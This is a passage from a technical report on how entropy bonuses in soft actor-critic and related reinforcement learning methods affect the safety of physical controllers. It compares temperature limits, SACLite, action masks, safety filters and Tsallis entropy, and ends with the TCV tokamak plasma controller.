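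When the entropy target is an average, higher entropy in easier states can offset lower entropy in harder ones. If there are too few easier states, the temperature keeps rising for as long as the policy stays safe. At the rate above, it could grow about 20-fold in 10,000 updates. As it rises, a fixed penalty for failure matters less relative to the entropy reward, so the policy eventually meets its target by taking unsafe actions.

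Some designers set a minimum for the temperature itself. In *Information-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gas Source Localization using sUAS*, Giri, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained SAC to help a simulated drone find a gas leak. They set the target entropy to −0.5 per command and gave the temperature a minimum "to prevent exploration collapse". In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) used SAC, among other methods, to steer a simulated underwater vehicle with eight thrusters along a pipeline. Their target was −1.8 in total, where the usual rule would give −8, and their temperature could not fall below 0.018.

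| Controller | Target per command | Matching σ | Share of the range an even spread would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | −1 | 0.089 | 18% |
| Gas-seeking drone | −0.5 | 0.147 | 30% |
| Pipeline vehicle | −0.225 | 0.193 | 40% |

Both designs allow much more randomness than usual. The drone's commands are velocities of up to 8 metres per second, so a σ of 0.147 means about 1.2 metres per second of noise in each direction. That is reasonable for a machine that has to search, but it would be dangerous near an obstacle. For safety there, Giri and colleagues rely on a separate filter, not the policy. The filter corrects every velocity command before the drone carries it out.

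The filter intervened in 84 to 89% of steps when the learned policy was involved, compared with 7 to 13% for two versions that flew by conventional planning alone. Giri and colleagues attribute this to aggressive exploration near obstacles. The drone found 79% of moving sources, whereas the conventional versions had success rates of about 30%. It never broke its safety limit, but that was because of the filter rather than the learned policy. The experiment did not vary the target or the floor, so it cannot show how much of the extra intervention came from entropy.

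Chin and colleagues switched the noise off for evaluation, but a temperature floor still leaves some bias in the objective. At α = 0.018, the objective adds 0.018 × 8 × ln 10 = 0.33 of reward per step for a situation that gives each of the eight thrusters ten times as much usable range. Whether that could change the vehicle's behaviour depends on how large its other rewards are, so a floor that is harmless in one task may not be in another. PPO and a related algorithm were the best learned controllers in Chin and colleagues' comparison, but they trained for 20 million steps and SAC for only 1.8 million, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of entropy.

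### A bonus that changes how long an episode lasts

Ending an episode also ends the entropy bonus. As with the penalties for failure, this can reward the controller for prolonging the episode if its policy's entropy is positive and for ending it early if that entropy is negative. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation.

At a discount factor of 0.99, an entropy of H at every step adds up to 100αH if the episode never ends. For a single Gaussian command this gives:

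| σ | Entropy per step | Total bonus if the episode never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.19 | −319α |
| 0.05 | −1.58 | −158α |
| 0.1 | −0.88 | −88α |
| 0.242 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | +50α |

The entropy term therefore penalizes a precise controller for every step it keeps operating. If ending the episode carries no penalty, continuing is worthwhile only when the task reward per step exceeds −αH, which is 0.18 at σ = 0.1 and α = 0.2. The entropy penalty grows with the number of commands. With four commands at σ = 0.1, the total is −353α, so a controller that earns no other reward would do better to crash at once and accept a crash penalty of 100 whenever α is above 0.28. Above σ = 0.242, the entropy term becomes positive and rewards the controller for delaying the end of its task.

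Both distortions can occur in the same training run. At the start, the policy is close to uniform and the temperature is high, which favours long episodes. Once the policy becomes precise, its entropy is negative, and any temperature still above zero favours short episodes.

Yu and colleagues demonstrated the first distortion with a chain of five positions. The controller starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step, and finishes when it reaches the right end. Commands from 0.8 to 1 move it right and all others move it left. A uniform policy has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69, which earns a bonus of 0.14 per step at α = 0.2. After the step loss, wandering earns 0.09 per step, or about 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, while finishing earns no positive reward from the task.

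SAC with this fixed temperature made almost no progress over nine training runs. With automatic tuning, it learned the task only after α had fallen enough to bring the bonus below 0.05 per step. When Yu and colleagues changed the task so that reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, the problem disappeared, as expected if the cause was the missing bonus after termination.

A simulated two-legged walker did something similar. It earned a reward of up to 300 for reaching a distant goal and lost 100 for falling. After about a million steps of training with SAC, it began doing the splits on the ground, where it could neither fall nor advance, and collected entropy bonuses until the time limit. The bonuses faded at about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the walker was still struggling to unlearn this behavior. A small final temperature therefore doesn't prove that the bonus was harmless,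 because the policy may have settled into a poor solution while the temperature was high.

Like Sabatini and colleagues, Yu and colleagues do not count reaching a time limit as a real ending. Neither do Giri and colleagues, nor does *OASIS* (2026), a study of safety-constrained robot navigation with SAC. Counting time limits as real endings would add to the distortion.

### SACLite and SACZero

Yu and colleagues proposed two remedies. SACLite removes the entropy term from the critics' target, leaving r + γQ(s′, a′), but keeps it in the policy update. SACZero keeps entropy in both places but subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus in the critics' target, so that the bonus averages about zero. Both fixed the problem in the chain task and let the walker get out of the splits quickly.

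The two remedies remove different amounts of objective bias. In the earlier fork between a narrow bridge and an open yard, SACZero subtracts the same amount from both routes, so the yard still has the higher value at α = 0.1. SACLite compares the plain values, 1.0 for the bridge and 0.8 for the yard. It takes the bridge 88% of the time instead of 43%, and its mode policy always takes the bridge. SAC-AdaEnt, from Zhang and colleagues, also uses plain values, but only in states where they differ greatly from the soft values.

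Yu and colleagues also used this difference to diagnose why SAC did poorly in tasks without early termination. They considered two explanations. Either the average bonus kept shifting as the temperature changed, which made the values hard to learn, or the bonus steered the policy towards the wrong behaviour. SACZero removes only the first problem. When a simulated arm had to push a box, SACZero did about as well as SACLite, and both did much better than SAC, which suggests that the shifting average was the cause. When the task was to pick up a box, SACLite did best, followed by SACZero and then SAC, so both explanations seem to apply.

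The advantage varied across the other tasks. On four standard walking and running tasks, including the hopper, the three methods had nearly the same results. On eight further control tasks, SACLite was much better than SAC on three and about equal on the rest. Starting SAC at α = 0.1 instead of 1 sometimes helped, but on rough terrain the lower start made SACLite's walker worse because it explored too little.

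The most useful experiment for judging safety used six tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. The robot was allowed an average of at most one safety violation per 2,000 steps, and the algorithm automatically adjusted the penalty for violations to meet this limit. By the end of training, SACLite and SACZero met it on all six tasks. SAC did not meet it on the pushing tasks, where it also reached fewer goals. Yu and colleagues suspect that the shifting entropy bonus caused this, since the changing penalty already made the values unstable. The experiment measured safety violations directly, but the limit applied to an average, and violations did not end the episode as a real crash would.

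They also tested whether removing the bonus from the critics reduces robustness. In a navigation task like Eysenbach and Levine's, they added an L-shaped obstacle after training and ran the stochastic policies for 500 episodes. SACLite had an average return of 9.68 and SAC 9.46, against a best possible return of about 10.3 without the obstacle. Randomness in the actions therefore seems to be enough for getting around a new obstacle. The pendulum's protection came from something else, because Massiani and colleagues switched the noise off before testing.

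### Keeping entropy out of the estimate of danger

A designer can keep the entropy bonus in the reward estimate and measure danger separately. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, for a power-grid controller that reroutes electricity by switching connections. Their Safety-SAC has a reward critic with the usual entropy term and a safety critic without one. The safety critic estimates future line overloads and voltage violations, so an action cannot look less dangerous merely because it leads to a state with more room for randomness.

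In the test that comes closest to isolating the effect of this change, Safety-SAC replaced ordinary SAC inside ACE, an existing method in which a language model suggests actions. The table gives violation rates on two simulated grids.

| Grid and method | Line overloads | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| 36-bus, ACE | 1.38% | 2.46% |
| 36-bus, ACE with Safety-SAC | 1.50% | 3.67% |
| 118-bus, ACE | 0.85% | 6.79% |
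| 118-bus, ACE with Safety-SAC | 0.49% | 3.11% |

Safety-SAC roughly halved violations on the large grid but increased them on the small one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the safety critic penalises some actions too heavily on the small grid. Their published settings make that doubtful, because they penalise the policy only when the safety critic's output exceeds 1, and that output always lies between 0 and 1. As described, the penalty would never apply, and the safety critic could affect the policy only through the network layers it shares with the reward critic. An entropy-free danger estimate is a sound idea, but these results are weak evidence for it.

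### A budget for the whole trajectory

In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan and colleagues make two changes to automatic tuning. They learn reward and entropy separately, and they limit entropy over all future steps instead of at a single step.

The separation deals with the shifting values that Yu and colleagues had noticed. For four commands at the usual target, the entropy part of a soft value is roughly −400α at a discount factor of 0.99. When α falls from 1 to 0.1, this part moves from −400 to −40 even if the policy has not changed at all, and an ordinary critic has to relearn every value. The new method repeats four steps:

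1. A reward critic Q_r learns the expected discounted reward.
2. An entropy critic Q_e learns the expected discounted entropy from the next step onwards.
3. The policy maximises Q_r + α(−ln π + Q_e).
4. The temperature falls if −ln π + Q_e is above the budget on average, and rises if it is below.

Neither critic includes the temperature α, so changing α does not change their targets. The entropy budget is ρH₀/(1 − γ), where H₀ is the usual target of −1 per action dimension and ρ is a factor the designer chooses. Because H₀ is negative, a larger ρ means less randomness.

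The trajectory budget and the ordinary target would be equivalent if the states in a training batch came from the current policy's long-run behaviour, because the average discounted entropy would then equal the average entropy per step divided by 1 − γ. They differ because the batch comes from stored experience, much of it from older policies. The ordinary rule averages the current policy's entropy over those stored states. The trajectory rule uses the policy's discounted entropy along the trajectories it would follow from those states, so it depends more on the states that the machine now visits.

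The vehicle in the narrow passages would therefore have the same problem under a trajectory budget. The objective bias also remains, because the policy update still includes the entropy of future states. At the same temperature, the exact optimal policy is the one ordinary MaxEnt training would find.

Zhan and colleagues added their changes to DSAC-T, a version of SAC that learns the distribution of returns as well as their average. On eight simulated tasks, the modified algorithm matched or beat all seven algorithms they compared it with. The average return rose from 7,086 to 8,640 on a four-legged robot and from 6,424 to 7,780 on a two-legged walker. On the hopper, the rise from 3,660 to 3,901 was well within the variation between runs. For a simulated humanoid with 17 commands, they added the changes one at a time.

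| Version | Average return, five runs |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T, ρ = 1 | 10,829 ± 243 |
| DSAC-T, ρ = 20 | 11,455 ± 404 |
| With separate critics, ρ = 20 | 11,786 ± 374 |
| With separate critics and trajectory budget, ρ = 20 | 12,542 ± 280 |

Simply lowering the target produced more than a third of the total gain. The gain from separate critics is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance. The evidence for the trajectory budget's contribution is stronger, at about 3.6 standard errors.

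A ρ of 20 is also surprising because it sets a target average entropy of −20 per command, which for an unsquashed Gaussian means a σ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A squashed policy can also reach this target by pushing its commands against their limits, but either way, almost no randomness is left. The budget probably helps the humanoid largely by driving the temperature towards zero. At ρ = 30, the full method's return fell to 11,747, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to too little exploration.

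They also prove that the return is at most the return of the best MaxEnt policy plus α times the entropy that the budget removes, and they offer this as a reason to choose the budget carefully. Raising this upper bound does not guarantee a higher return.

Entropy in the critics' targets may not always destabilise learning. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of training SAC's critics on 14 tasks, in roughly 27,000 runs. The most successful used rewards and entropy bonuses from several consecutive stored steps, although earlier research had found that including every step's entropy made learning unstable. Kleuker and colleagues did not test the same critics without entropy, so their result does not contradict SACLite's advantage, but it suggests that other details of critic training can matter as much.

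None of these results measures safety. Zhan and colleagues score each run by its highest returns in the last tenth of training, which shows how well a controller can perform but may leave out the episodes in which it fell.

### Temperatures that depend on the state

The temperature should be low in the narrow passages and higher elsewhere. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets it separately for each state, using an estimate of how often the algorithm has updated that state's value. More updates make the value more reliable, so the temperature can fall and the policy can follow the value more closely. This is sensible for exploration but risky for a machine that can break. Once a controller works reasonably well, it rarely comes close to an accident, so a count-based rule would tend to keep the temperature high in the states where an accident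 is near.

A safety-minded version would lower the temperature α in states where few actions are viable. In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem with one narrow window, the MaxEnt policy chooses the good state 43% of the time when α = 1 everywhere. Reducing α almost to zero in the good state alone removes nearly all of the penalty for acting precisely there, which raises the state's soft value from −0.60 to 0.99 and the chance of choosing it to 78%.

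However, whether this remedy works depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the same commands run from −10 to 10, every entropy rises by ln 10, and the window has a positive entropy of 0.69. With a uniform temperature, the choice between the states doesn't change, because both gain equally. But lowering the temperature in the good state now removes a bonus instead of a penalty, and the chance of choosing that state falls from 43% to 27%. A designer can avoid this by measuring entropy relative to a uniform distribution over the full range, so that it never exceeds zero. Lowering the temperature in a critical state then always makes that state more attractive.

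The designer also needs a way to recognise critical states, such as SAC-AdaEnt's comparison of values. An entropy-free safety critic could also identify them, but it would have to be reliable near failures, where a careful controller collects the least data.

### Choosing between the limits

Running the mean action after training removes execution noise, so the choice between these methods depends mostly on the bias in their objectives and on how safely the machine behaves while it learns.

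| Method | Execution noise | Objective bias | Settings to choose | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic temperature | Held to an average | Shrinks as α falls | Target, starting temperature | Missed the violation limit on pushing tasks |
| SACLite | Held to an average | Future bonus removed | Same as above | Met the violation limit on six tasks |
| SACZero | Held to an average | Only the average bonus removed | Same, plus the averaging | Met the violation limit on six tasks |
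| Trajectory budget | Held to an average over the future | Shrinks as α falls | Budget for each task | None, only returns |
| Entropy-free safety critic | No direct limit | Removed from the danger estimate only | Violation limit, penalty weight | Better on one grid, worse on another |

SACLite is the simplest and best-supported way to remove the bias, and a good first choice for a quadrotor or a vehicle whose safe states allow few actions. It may be a poor choice for the pendulum. If the policy kept the pendulum near upright to keep future actions available, SACLite would remove that incentive along with the entropy bonus. Massiani and colleagues warn that a low final temperature would have a similar effect.

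Training SACLite on the pendulum would also help show why entropy protected it, because SACLite keeps the noise in training but drops the reward for future entropy. If SACLite's mode policy withstood disturbances as well as SAC's at matched noise levels, the designer could get the protection without that reward.

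## Keeping random choice inside a set of permitted actions

Tuning the temperature makes dangerous commands rarer, but a SAC policy can still issue every command in its range. Another approach, usually called action masking, keeps the entropy bonus but blocks dangerous commands. An external rule determines which actions are permitted in each state, and the controller chooses at random among them. The fence in the cliff example worked this way.

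### Removing an action or penalising it

Suppose a vehicle drives with a wall on its right. Its policy steers left with probability 50%, goes straight with 30% and steers right with 20%. A mask sets the probability of steering right to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.8. A penalty instead lowers the soft value of steering right by p, which multiplies its probability by e^(−p/α) before the policy rescales all three to sum to 1. The table assumes α = 1 and a controller that issues 10 commands a second for an hour beside the wall.

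| Treatment | Left | Straight on | Right, into the wall | Chance of at least one right turn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | practically 100% |
| Penalty of 5 | 62.4% | 37.4% | 0.17% | practically 100% |
| Penalty of 10 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.0011% | 34% |
| Penalty of 20 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.00000005% | 0.0019% |
| Mask | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |

As on the cliff, no finite penalty brings the last two columns to zero. The mask does so at every temperature.

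A mask removes dangerous execution noise but leaves objective bias. In the earlier fork between a narrow bridge and an open yard, masking the nine commands that leave the bridge makes the crossing perfectly safe. But only one command is then permitted on the bridge, so the policy there still has no entropy, and the vehicle still takes the yard 57% of the time.

### Guardian's changed value update

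*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a permitted set to a MaxEnt learner that combines recorded data with live experience. Its rule g(s, a) equals 1 if action a is in the permitted set for state s and 0 otherwise. The safe policy π_safe is the learner's policy π with all actions outside the permitted set removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, as in the example.

The critics then use π_safe to value the next state. With the usual soft value, their target is

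r + γ( E[Q(s′, a′)] + αH(π_safe(·|s′)) ), with a′ drawn from π_safe.

An ordinary SAC update would also average over forbidden actions. The controller can never try those actions, so live experience never corrects a wrong estimate of their value, and the error spreads to earlier states.

The entropy term has a minus sign in both the paper's formula and its algorithm. This contradicts the paper's definition of soft value and would penalise future randomness. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiments test the permitted set but not the standard MaxEnt objective. The convergence proof doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it covers a version that takes the best permitted action and has no entropy term.

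Guardian also executes a slightly different policy from the one its critics evaluate. When the learner proposes a forbidden action, Guardian carries out the nearest permitted one. In the wall example, "straight on" is nearest to "right", so the vehicle would go left and straight on equally often, while the critics would evaluate a policy that goes left 62.5% of the time and straight on 37.5%.

### Results on Atari games

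Cai and colleagues tested the full method on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, it averaged 3.02. RLPD, the method it extends, averaged 2.07, and the best competitor averaged 2.69. Part of the gain comes from new ways of sampling the training data, so a more informative comparison is their test on six games, in which they removed one component at a time.

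| Version | Amidar | Breakout | Crazy Climber | Freeway | James Bond | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 286 | 562 | 124,632 | 36 | 1,276 | 17,464 |
| Rule applied to executed actions only | 193 | 416 | 108,962 | 27 | 932 | 13,478 |
| No rule | 172 | 434 | 102,264 | 24 | 862 | 13,867 |

Correcting the executed actions without changing the value update kept less than a third of the benefit in four games and none in the other two.

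A further test on three games shows why. Cai and colleagues applied the same action filter to ordinary SAC but left its critics unchanged. Its scores rose at first and then collapsed, while its critics' errors kept growing. The time until the first safety violation stayed about as long as Guardian's, so counting violations alone would not have revealed the collapse.

The direct evidence on safety is harder to interpret. In the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the best alternative, a learned classifier that blocks actions. But if Guardian blocked every forbidden action, there would be no violations. Either the test counted events that the rule did not cover, or the rule did not always apply, and the paper does not explain which. It also reports a Seaquest score of 7,245 in one comparison and 3,062 in another, and gives no spread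 between training runs for either. The finding that the critics need information about the rule is plausible and appears in several tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Random commands from a predictive controller

A program can check every action on a short list against the rule, but it can't check every possible value of a continuous action such as a steering angle or motor torque. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, Gros and Zanon (2019) instead start from a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first command of the plan and then plans again. Their controller accepts only plans that keep the machine within its limits under every disturbance in an assumed range.

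To randomise its choice, the controller draws a random vector d and adds dᵀu to the cost of the plan, where u is the first command. It then minimises this cost under the same constraints. Every solution satisfies the constraints whatever d is, so every sample is safe if the model is right.

Gros and Zanon's design solves one planning problem for each command it draws. They also considered two designs that were more obvious, but found both too slow. In the first, the controller draws commands from a Gaussian until one is safe, but it has to solve a planning problem to check each candidate. In the second, it gives each command a probability proportional to exp(−cost), as a MaxEnt policy does, but drawing one command this way generally means solving many planning problems.

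Learning from the random commands is harder than generating them. Policy gradient methods require the gradient of a command's log probability with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose the best command is 0.8, the limit is 1, and the controller minimizes the altered cost ½(u − 0.8)² + du, where d is random with a standard deviation of 0.2. When d is −0.2, −0.4 or −0.6, the altered cost is lowest at 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4, but the limit makes the controller issue 1 each time. As a result, 16% of all commands are exactly 1. The probability density is infinite there, and its logarithm has no usable gradient.

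Gros and Zanon smooth the limit with a barrier, in effect a penalty of −τ ln(1 − u) that grows without bound as u approaches 1. At τ = 0.01, the value in their simulation, the three draws give commands of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98. Different draws now always give different commands, so the density is finite and differentiable. However, the command for d = 0 falls from 0.80 to 0.76. A smaller τ would reduce this drop, but if learning can also move the limit, the gradient breaks down as τ approaches zero.

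They tested the method on stable and unstable versions of a simulated linear system with two state variables. Performance improved in both, and the system stayed within its limit. They did not compare the method with any others.

### Cutting off a Gaussian

*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) applies the mask directly to a Gaussian policy by setting its density to zero outside the permitted set and rescaling the rest. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes this approach and two others that map the policy's whole output range into the permitted set.

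If each command has its own fixed lower and upper limit, exact formulas give the probabilities, the entropy and the samples. More complicated sets need approximations, and redrawing until a command is permitted can take very long. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a permitted set that starts at 0.4, only about one draw in 32,000 is permitted. Stolz and colleagues therefore stop redrawing after a fixed number of attempts and switch to a random walk inside the set, which is slower per sample but has a predictable running time.

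Earlier work avoided the difficult formulas by using the entropy and probabilities of the untruncated Gaussian. In this example, the untruncated Gaussian has an entropy of −0.88 and the truncated one −2.79. With the usual target entropy of −1, an algorithm that used −0.88 would lower the temperature, although the real policy is already far less random than the target. Stolz and colleagues report that the shortcut severely degrades performance and that accurate estimates significantly improved it on three benchmark tasks.

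### Correcting a command after the policy has chosen it

A safety filter is simpler to add. It leaves the policy unrestricted and replaces each forbidden command with a permitted one, usually the nearest. The gas-seeking drone had such a filter. The machine never carries out forbidden commands, but the policy keeps producing them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) examine action aliasing, a side effect in which many forbidden commands lead to the same corrected command and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't show the learner how far a command was from being permitted. They compared training that treats the filter as part of the machine with training that treats it as the last layer of the policy and passes gradients through it. Aliasing harmed the second method more, because the gradient is zero in directions where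 the filter cancels any change. Adding a penalty on the size of the correction helps, and with suitable remedies the second method matched or beat the first on a range of tasks.

For a MaxEnt controller, a filter can also distort the entropy bonus, because the algorithm measures the randomness of the proposed commands before the filter changes them. In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem at α = 1, the good state has a narrow window of workable commands. If a filter moves every command in that state into the window, the policy can propose any command there, so its entropy rises from −1.61 to 0.69 and the chance of choosing the good state rises from 43% to 88%. A mask would leave that chance at 43%, because the entropy would be measured only over commands inside the window.

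The filter corrects the bias in this case, but the controller never learns to be precise. Without the filter, it would miss the window 90% of the time. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns more generally that a controller may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. The distortion can also reduce safety margins. Beside a cliff, a filter makes every proposed move harmless, so the controller no longer gains entropy by keeping its distance.

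The designer also has to decide which command to store for learning. Storing the corrected command, which matches what the machine did, suits SAC but not PPO, because PPO needs commands from its current policy. *CommonPower* (2024), a framework for controlling electricity grids, describes this problem and offers a penalty for each correction as a way to inform the learner.

### Safety tilts

Some methods lower the probability of dangerous actions gradually instead of drawing a boundary. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *CONSTRAINED FLOW POLICY UPDATES*, train a flow policy, a neural network that turns random numbers into actions and can represent several separate clusters of good actions. In their theory, the safety constraint multiplies the probability of each action by

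exp(−k(C − c)²) if C > c, and by 1 otherwise,

before rescaling. Here C is the action's estimated future cost, c is a threshold and k sets the strength. With k = 1, actions that exceed the threshold by 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.37, 0.018 and 0.0001. The weight is never zero, so a tilt behaves like a penalty that grows with the estimated danger. The policy they train is a limiting case in which each random input leads to one action. It gives no guarantee either, since a large enough reward can outweigh the cost.

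Their constraint also limits the average cost of an episode, so it allows some violations. Of five methods compared on seven simulated tasks, only theirs kept its average final cost within budget on every task. Its cost did exceed the budget during training, peaking at 126 on a two-legged walker with a budget of 10.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study a related penalty method that maximises the entropy of the states and actions a controller visits. They prove that the final policy's expected constraint violation is at most a small amount that the designer chooses, though it may not be zero.

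### Tsallis entropy

Tsallis entropy replaces the logarithm in the usual formula with a power:

S = k(1 − Σ p(a)^q)/(q − 1).

With k = 1, it approaches ordinary entropy as q approaches 1. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) studies the case q = 2 and k = ½, where the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = max(Q(s, a)/α − c, 0),

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a straight line that reaches zero, whereas exp(Q/α) never does. For the three commands worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0 in the first table of this report, the two entropies give the worst command these probabilities:

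| Temperature α | Ordinary entropy | Tsallis entropy, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1 | 16.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 31.4% | 27.3% |

However, which commands get zero probability depends on differences in value, not on danger. At α = 1, the command worth 0.8 keeps a probability of 40%, even if that value hides a small chance of a crash. *Exploratory Control with Tsallis Entropy for Latent Factor Models* (2022) also notes that the policy may exclude nothing when the values are close together or the entropy weight is large. According to *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022), such policies often explore too little.

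When commands are continuous, the zero probabilities can disappear. *q-exponential family for policy optimization* (2024) points out that most Tsallis methods approximate the ideal policy with a Gaussian, which gives every command some probability. *SafeTAC*, by Kim, Heo and Oh, uses a mixture of Gaussians squashed into the motors' permitted range, so the robots can still issue any command in that range. A separate constraint limits the average cost of the worst outcomes.

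They trained robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with three values of q. The table gives the total violations during training. TRC has no entropy bonus, and WCSAC is a safety-constrained version of SAC.

| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Jackal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTAC, q = 1 (ordinary entropy) | 119,000 | 59,000 | 35,000 | 385,000 |
| SafeTAC, q = 1.2 | 116,000 | 61,000 | 30,000 | 223,000 |
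| SafeTAC, q = 1.4 | 131,000 | 80,000 | 25,000 | 247,000 |
| TRC | 83,000 | 65,000 | 45,000 | 201,000 |
| WCSAC | 77,000 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 96,000 |

Tsallis entropy helped clearly on Jackal and somewhat on Doggo, but at q = 1.4 it worsened results on Point and Car. WCSAC had the fewest violations with ordinary entropy, but its behavior was so cautious that it earned little reward. On a real Jackal robot, SafeTAC finished ten runs without a collision and earned twice TRC's reward, but it had about twice as many violations (20.7 against 10.0). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that entropy regularization can make the policy slightly more dangerous.

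| Method | Probability of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Mask or truncated Gaussian | Zero, if the rule is right |
| Filter after sampling | Zero for executed commands, above zero for proposed ones |
| Gros and Zanon's controller | Zero, if the model covers every disturbance |
| Safety tilt | Above zero |
| Exact Tsallis policy, q = 2 | Zero only if the action's value is low enough |
| SafeTAC | Above zero |

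### When the rule fails

A rule that checks only the next state can eventually leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes 20 decisions a second. It needs 10 metres to stop but moves only half a metre between decisions. A rule that forbids only commands that would hit the wall before the next decision permits full speed until the last half metre. By then every command leads to a crash, so the permitted set is empty. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this by permitting only viable actions. Guardian's convergence proof assumes that every state has a permitted action.

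Computing the set of permitted actions quickly is difficult. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that masking needs an efficient way to find a set that is both safe and large enough to be useful. Gros and Zanon build their set from a model and a range of disturbances, and adjust both to keep them consistent with every transition in the data. They state that with finite data, the controller is safe with a probability below 1, which they do not calculate.

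A mistaken rule can also be worse than no rule. If the rule in the wall example confused "straight on" with "right", the mask would remove the harmless command and raise the chance of hitting the wall from 20% to 29%.

The experiments provide little evidence about such errors. Cai and colleagues tested critics that ignore the rule, but they didn't test the effect of an incorrect rule. Gros and Zanon clipped the noise in their simulation at a fixed maximum, so the system never faced the arbitrarily large disturbances that a Gaussian model of the wind would allow.

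## The TCV tokamak: training with noise and running without it

A mask or filter lets a controller keep choosing actions at random within limits. A simpler option is to use randomness only in training, then run the machine on the policy's mean action. Researchers did this on the TCV tokamak, a Swiss fusion device, where the controller had to issue 19 commands every tenth of a millisecond.

### A plasma controller that learned in simulation

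A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, inside a ring-shaped vessel. Magnet coils keep the plasma off the walls and give it the shape physicists want to study. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes one neural network trained to control all 19 coils of the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), whose vessel is 1.5 metres high. The network reads 92 magnetic and electrical signals and sends a voltage command to each coil 10,000 times a second.

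Tall plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but they drift up or down more easily. In one test the drift had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected displacement would grow by a factor of 2.7 in about 0.7 milliseconds, which is enough time for seven commands. The displacement from a random push would grow about 16-fold if it went uncorrected for 2 milliseconds.

The network learned on 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel, usually for one to three days. To explore, the training policy drew each coil's voltage from a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the network computed from its inputs. Like SAC, the learning algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), has an actor and a critic, but its critic estimates future reward without an entropy bonus. The controller therefore had execution noise during training but no objective bias from an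 entropy bonus.

The noise may still have influenced what the controller learned. The simulation stopped with a large penalty whenever the plasma or the coils crossed certain limits. Random commands make it more likely that a policy will cross these limits by accident, so training with noise favors policies that stay further from them.

### Only the mean ran on the machine

Degrave and colleagues considered the randomness useful only for exploration, so they took the mean of the Gaussian as the final controller. Signal processing and logging use half of TCV's 100-microsecond control cycle, which left the network 50 microseconds to compute its commands. The team removed every calculation unnecessary for control, including the exploration variance, and compiled the rest into code with a guaranteed running time. Less than 2% of the network's 266,280 parameters are used only to compute the standard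 deviations, so leaving them out probably saved little time.

During training, the team also monitored how well the deterministic policy performed, because the noisy policy's scores measure a different controller. They then ran every compiled policy through an automated benchmark before using it, to make sure it always met the time limit.

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network at a preset time. Nobody adjusted the network after training. In the first demonstration, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres for the shape. The researchers had aimed for 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In later experiments, the network held the tall, unstable plasma and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

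One pair of experiments gave a simple test of repeatability. The team ran the same controller with the same objectives twice, first without external heating and then with it. The two runs should have been alike until the heating came on, and the controller did perform similarly in both up to that point. This is only one comparison, and it tests the whole system, not just the network. Even a deterministic network gives different commands from run to run, because sensor noise and small differences in the plasma change its inputs.

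A repeatable controller can still make the same error every time. Some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation, settled at a constant distance from their targets. Tracey, Michi and colleagues reduced such errors in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) by giving the network its current error and the error accumulated so far. Their improvements, including changes to the reward, made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation.

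### Later controllers, and the missing comparison

Tracey and colleagues also ran their new controllers on TCV. They used the same learning algorithm and basic experimental design as the 2022 study, so they probably ran the controllers on the policy's mean action as well.

The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego is more directly related to MaxEnt control, because Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained its controllers with SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2. Their paper does not state whether the controllers used the policy's mean action or a random sample when running on the machine. If they used samples, the noise probably mattered less than in training, because the real controller chose a new command every quarter of a millisecond and the simulated one every millisecond. In the linear problem, redrawing the noise more often made successive pushes cancel.

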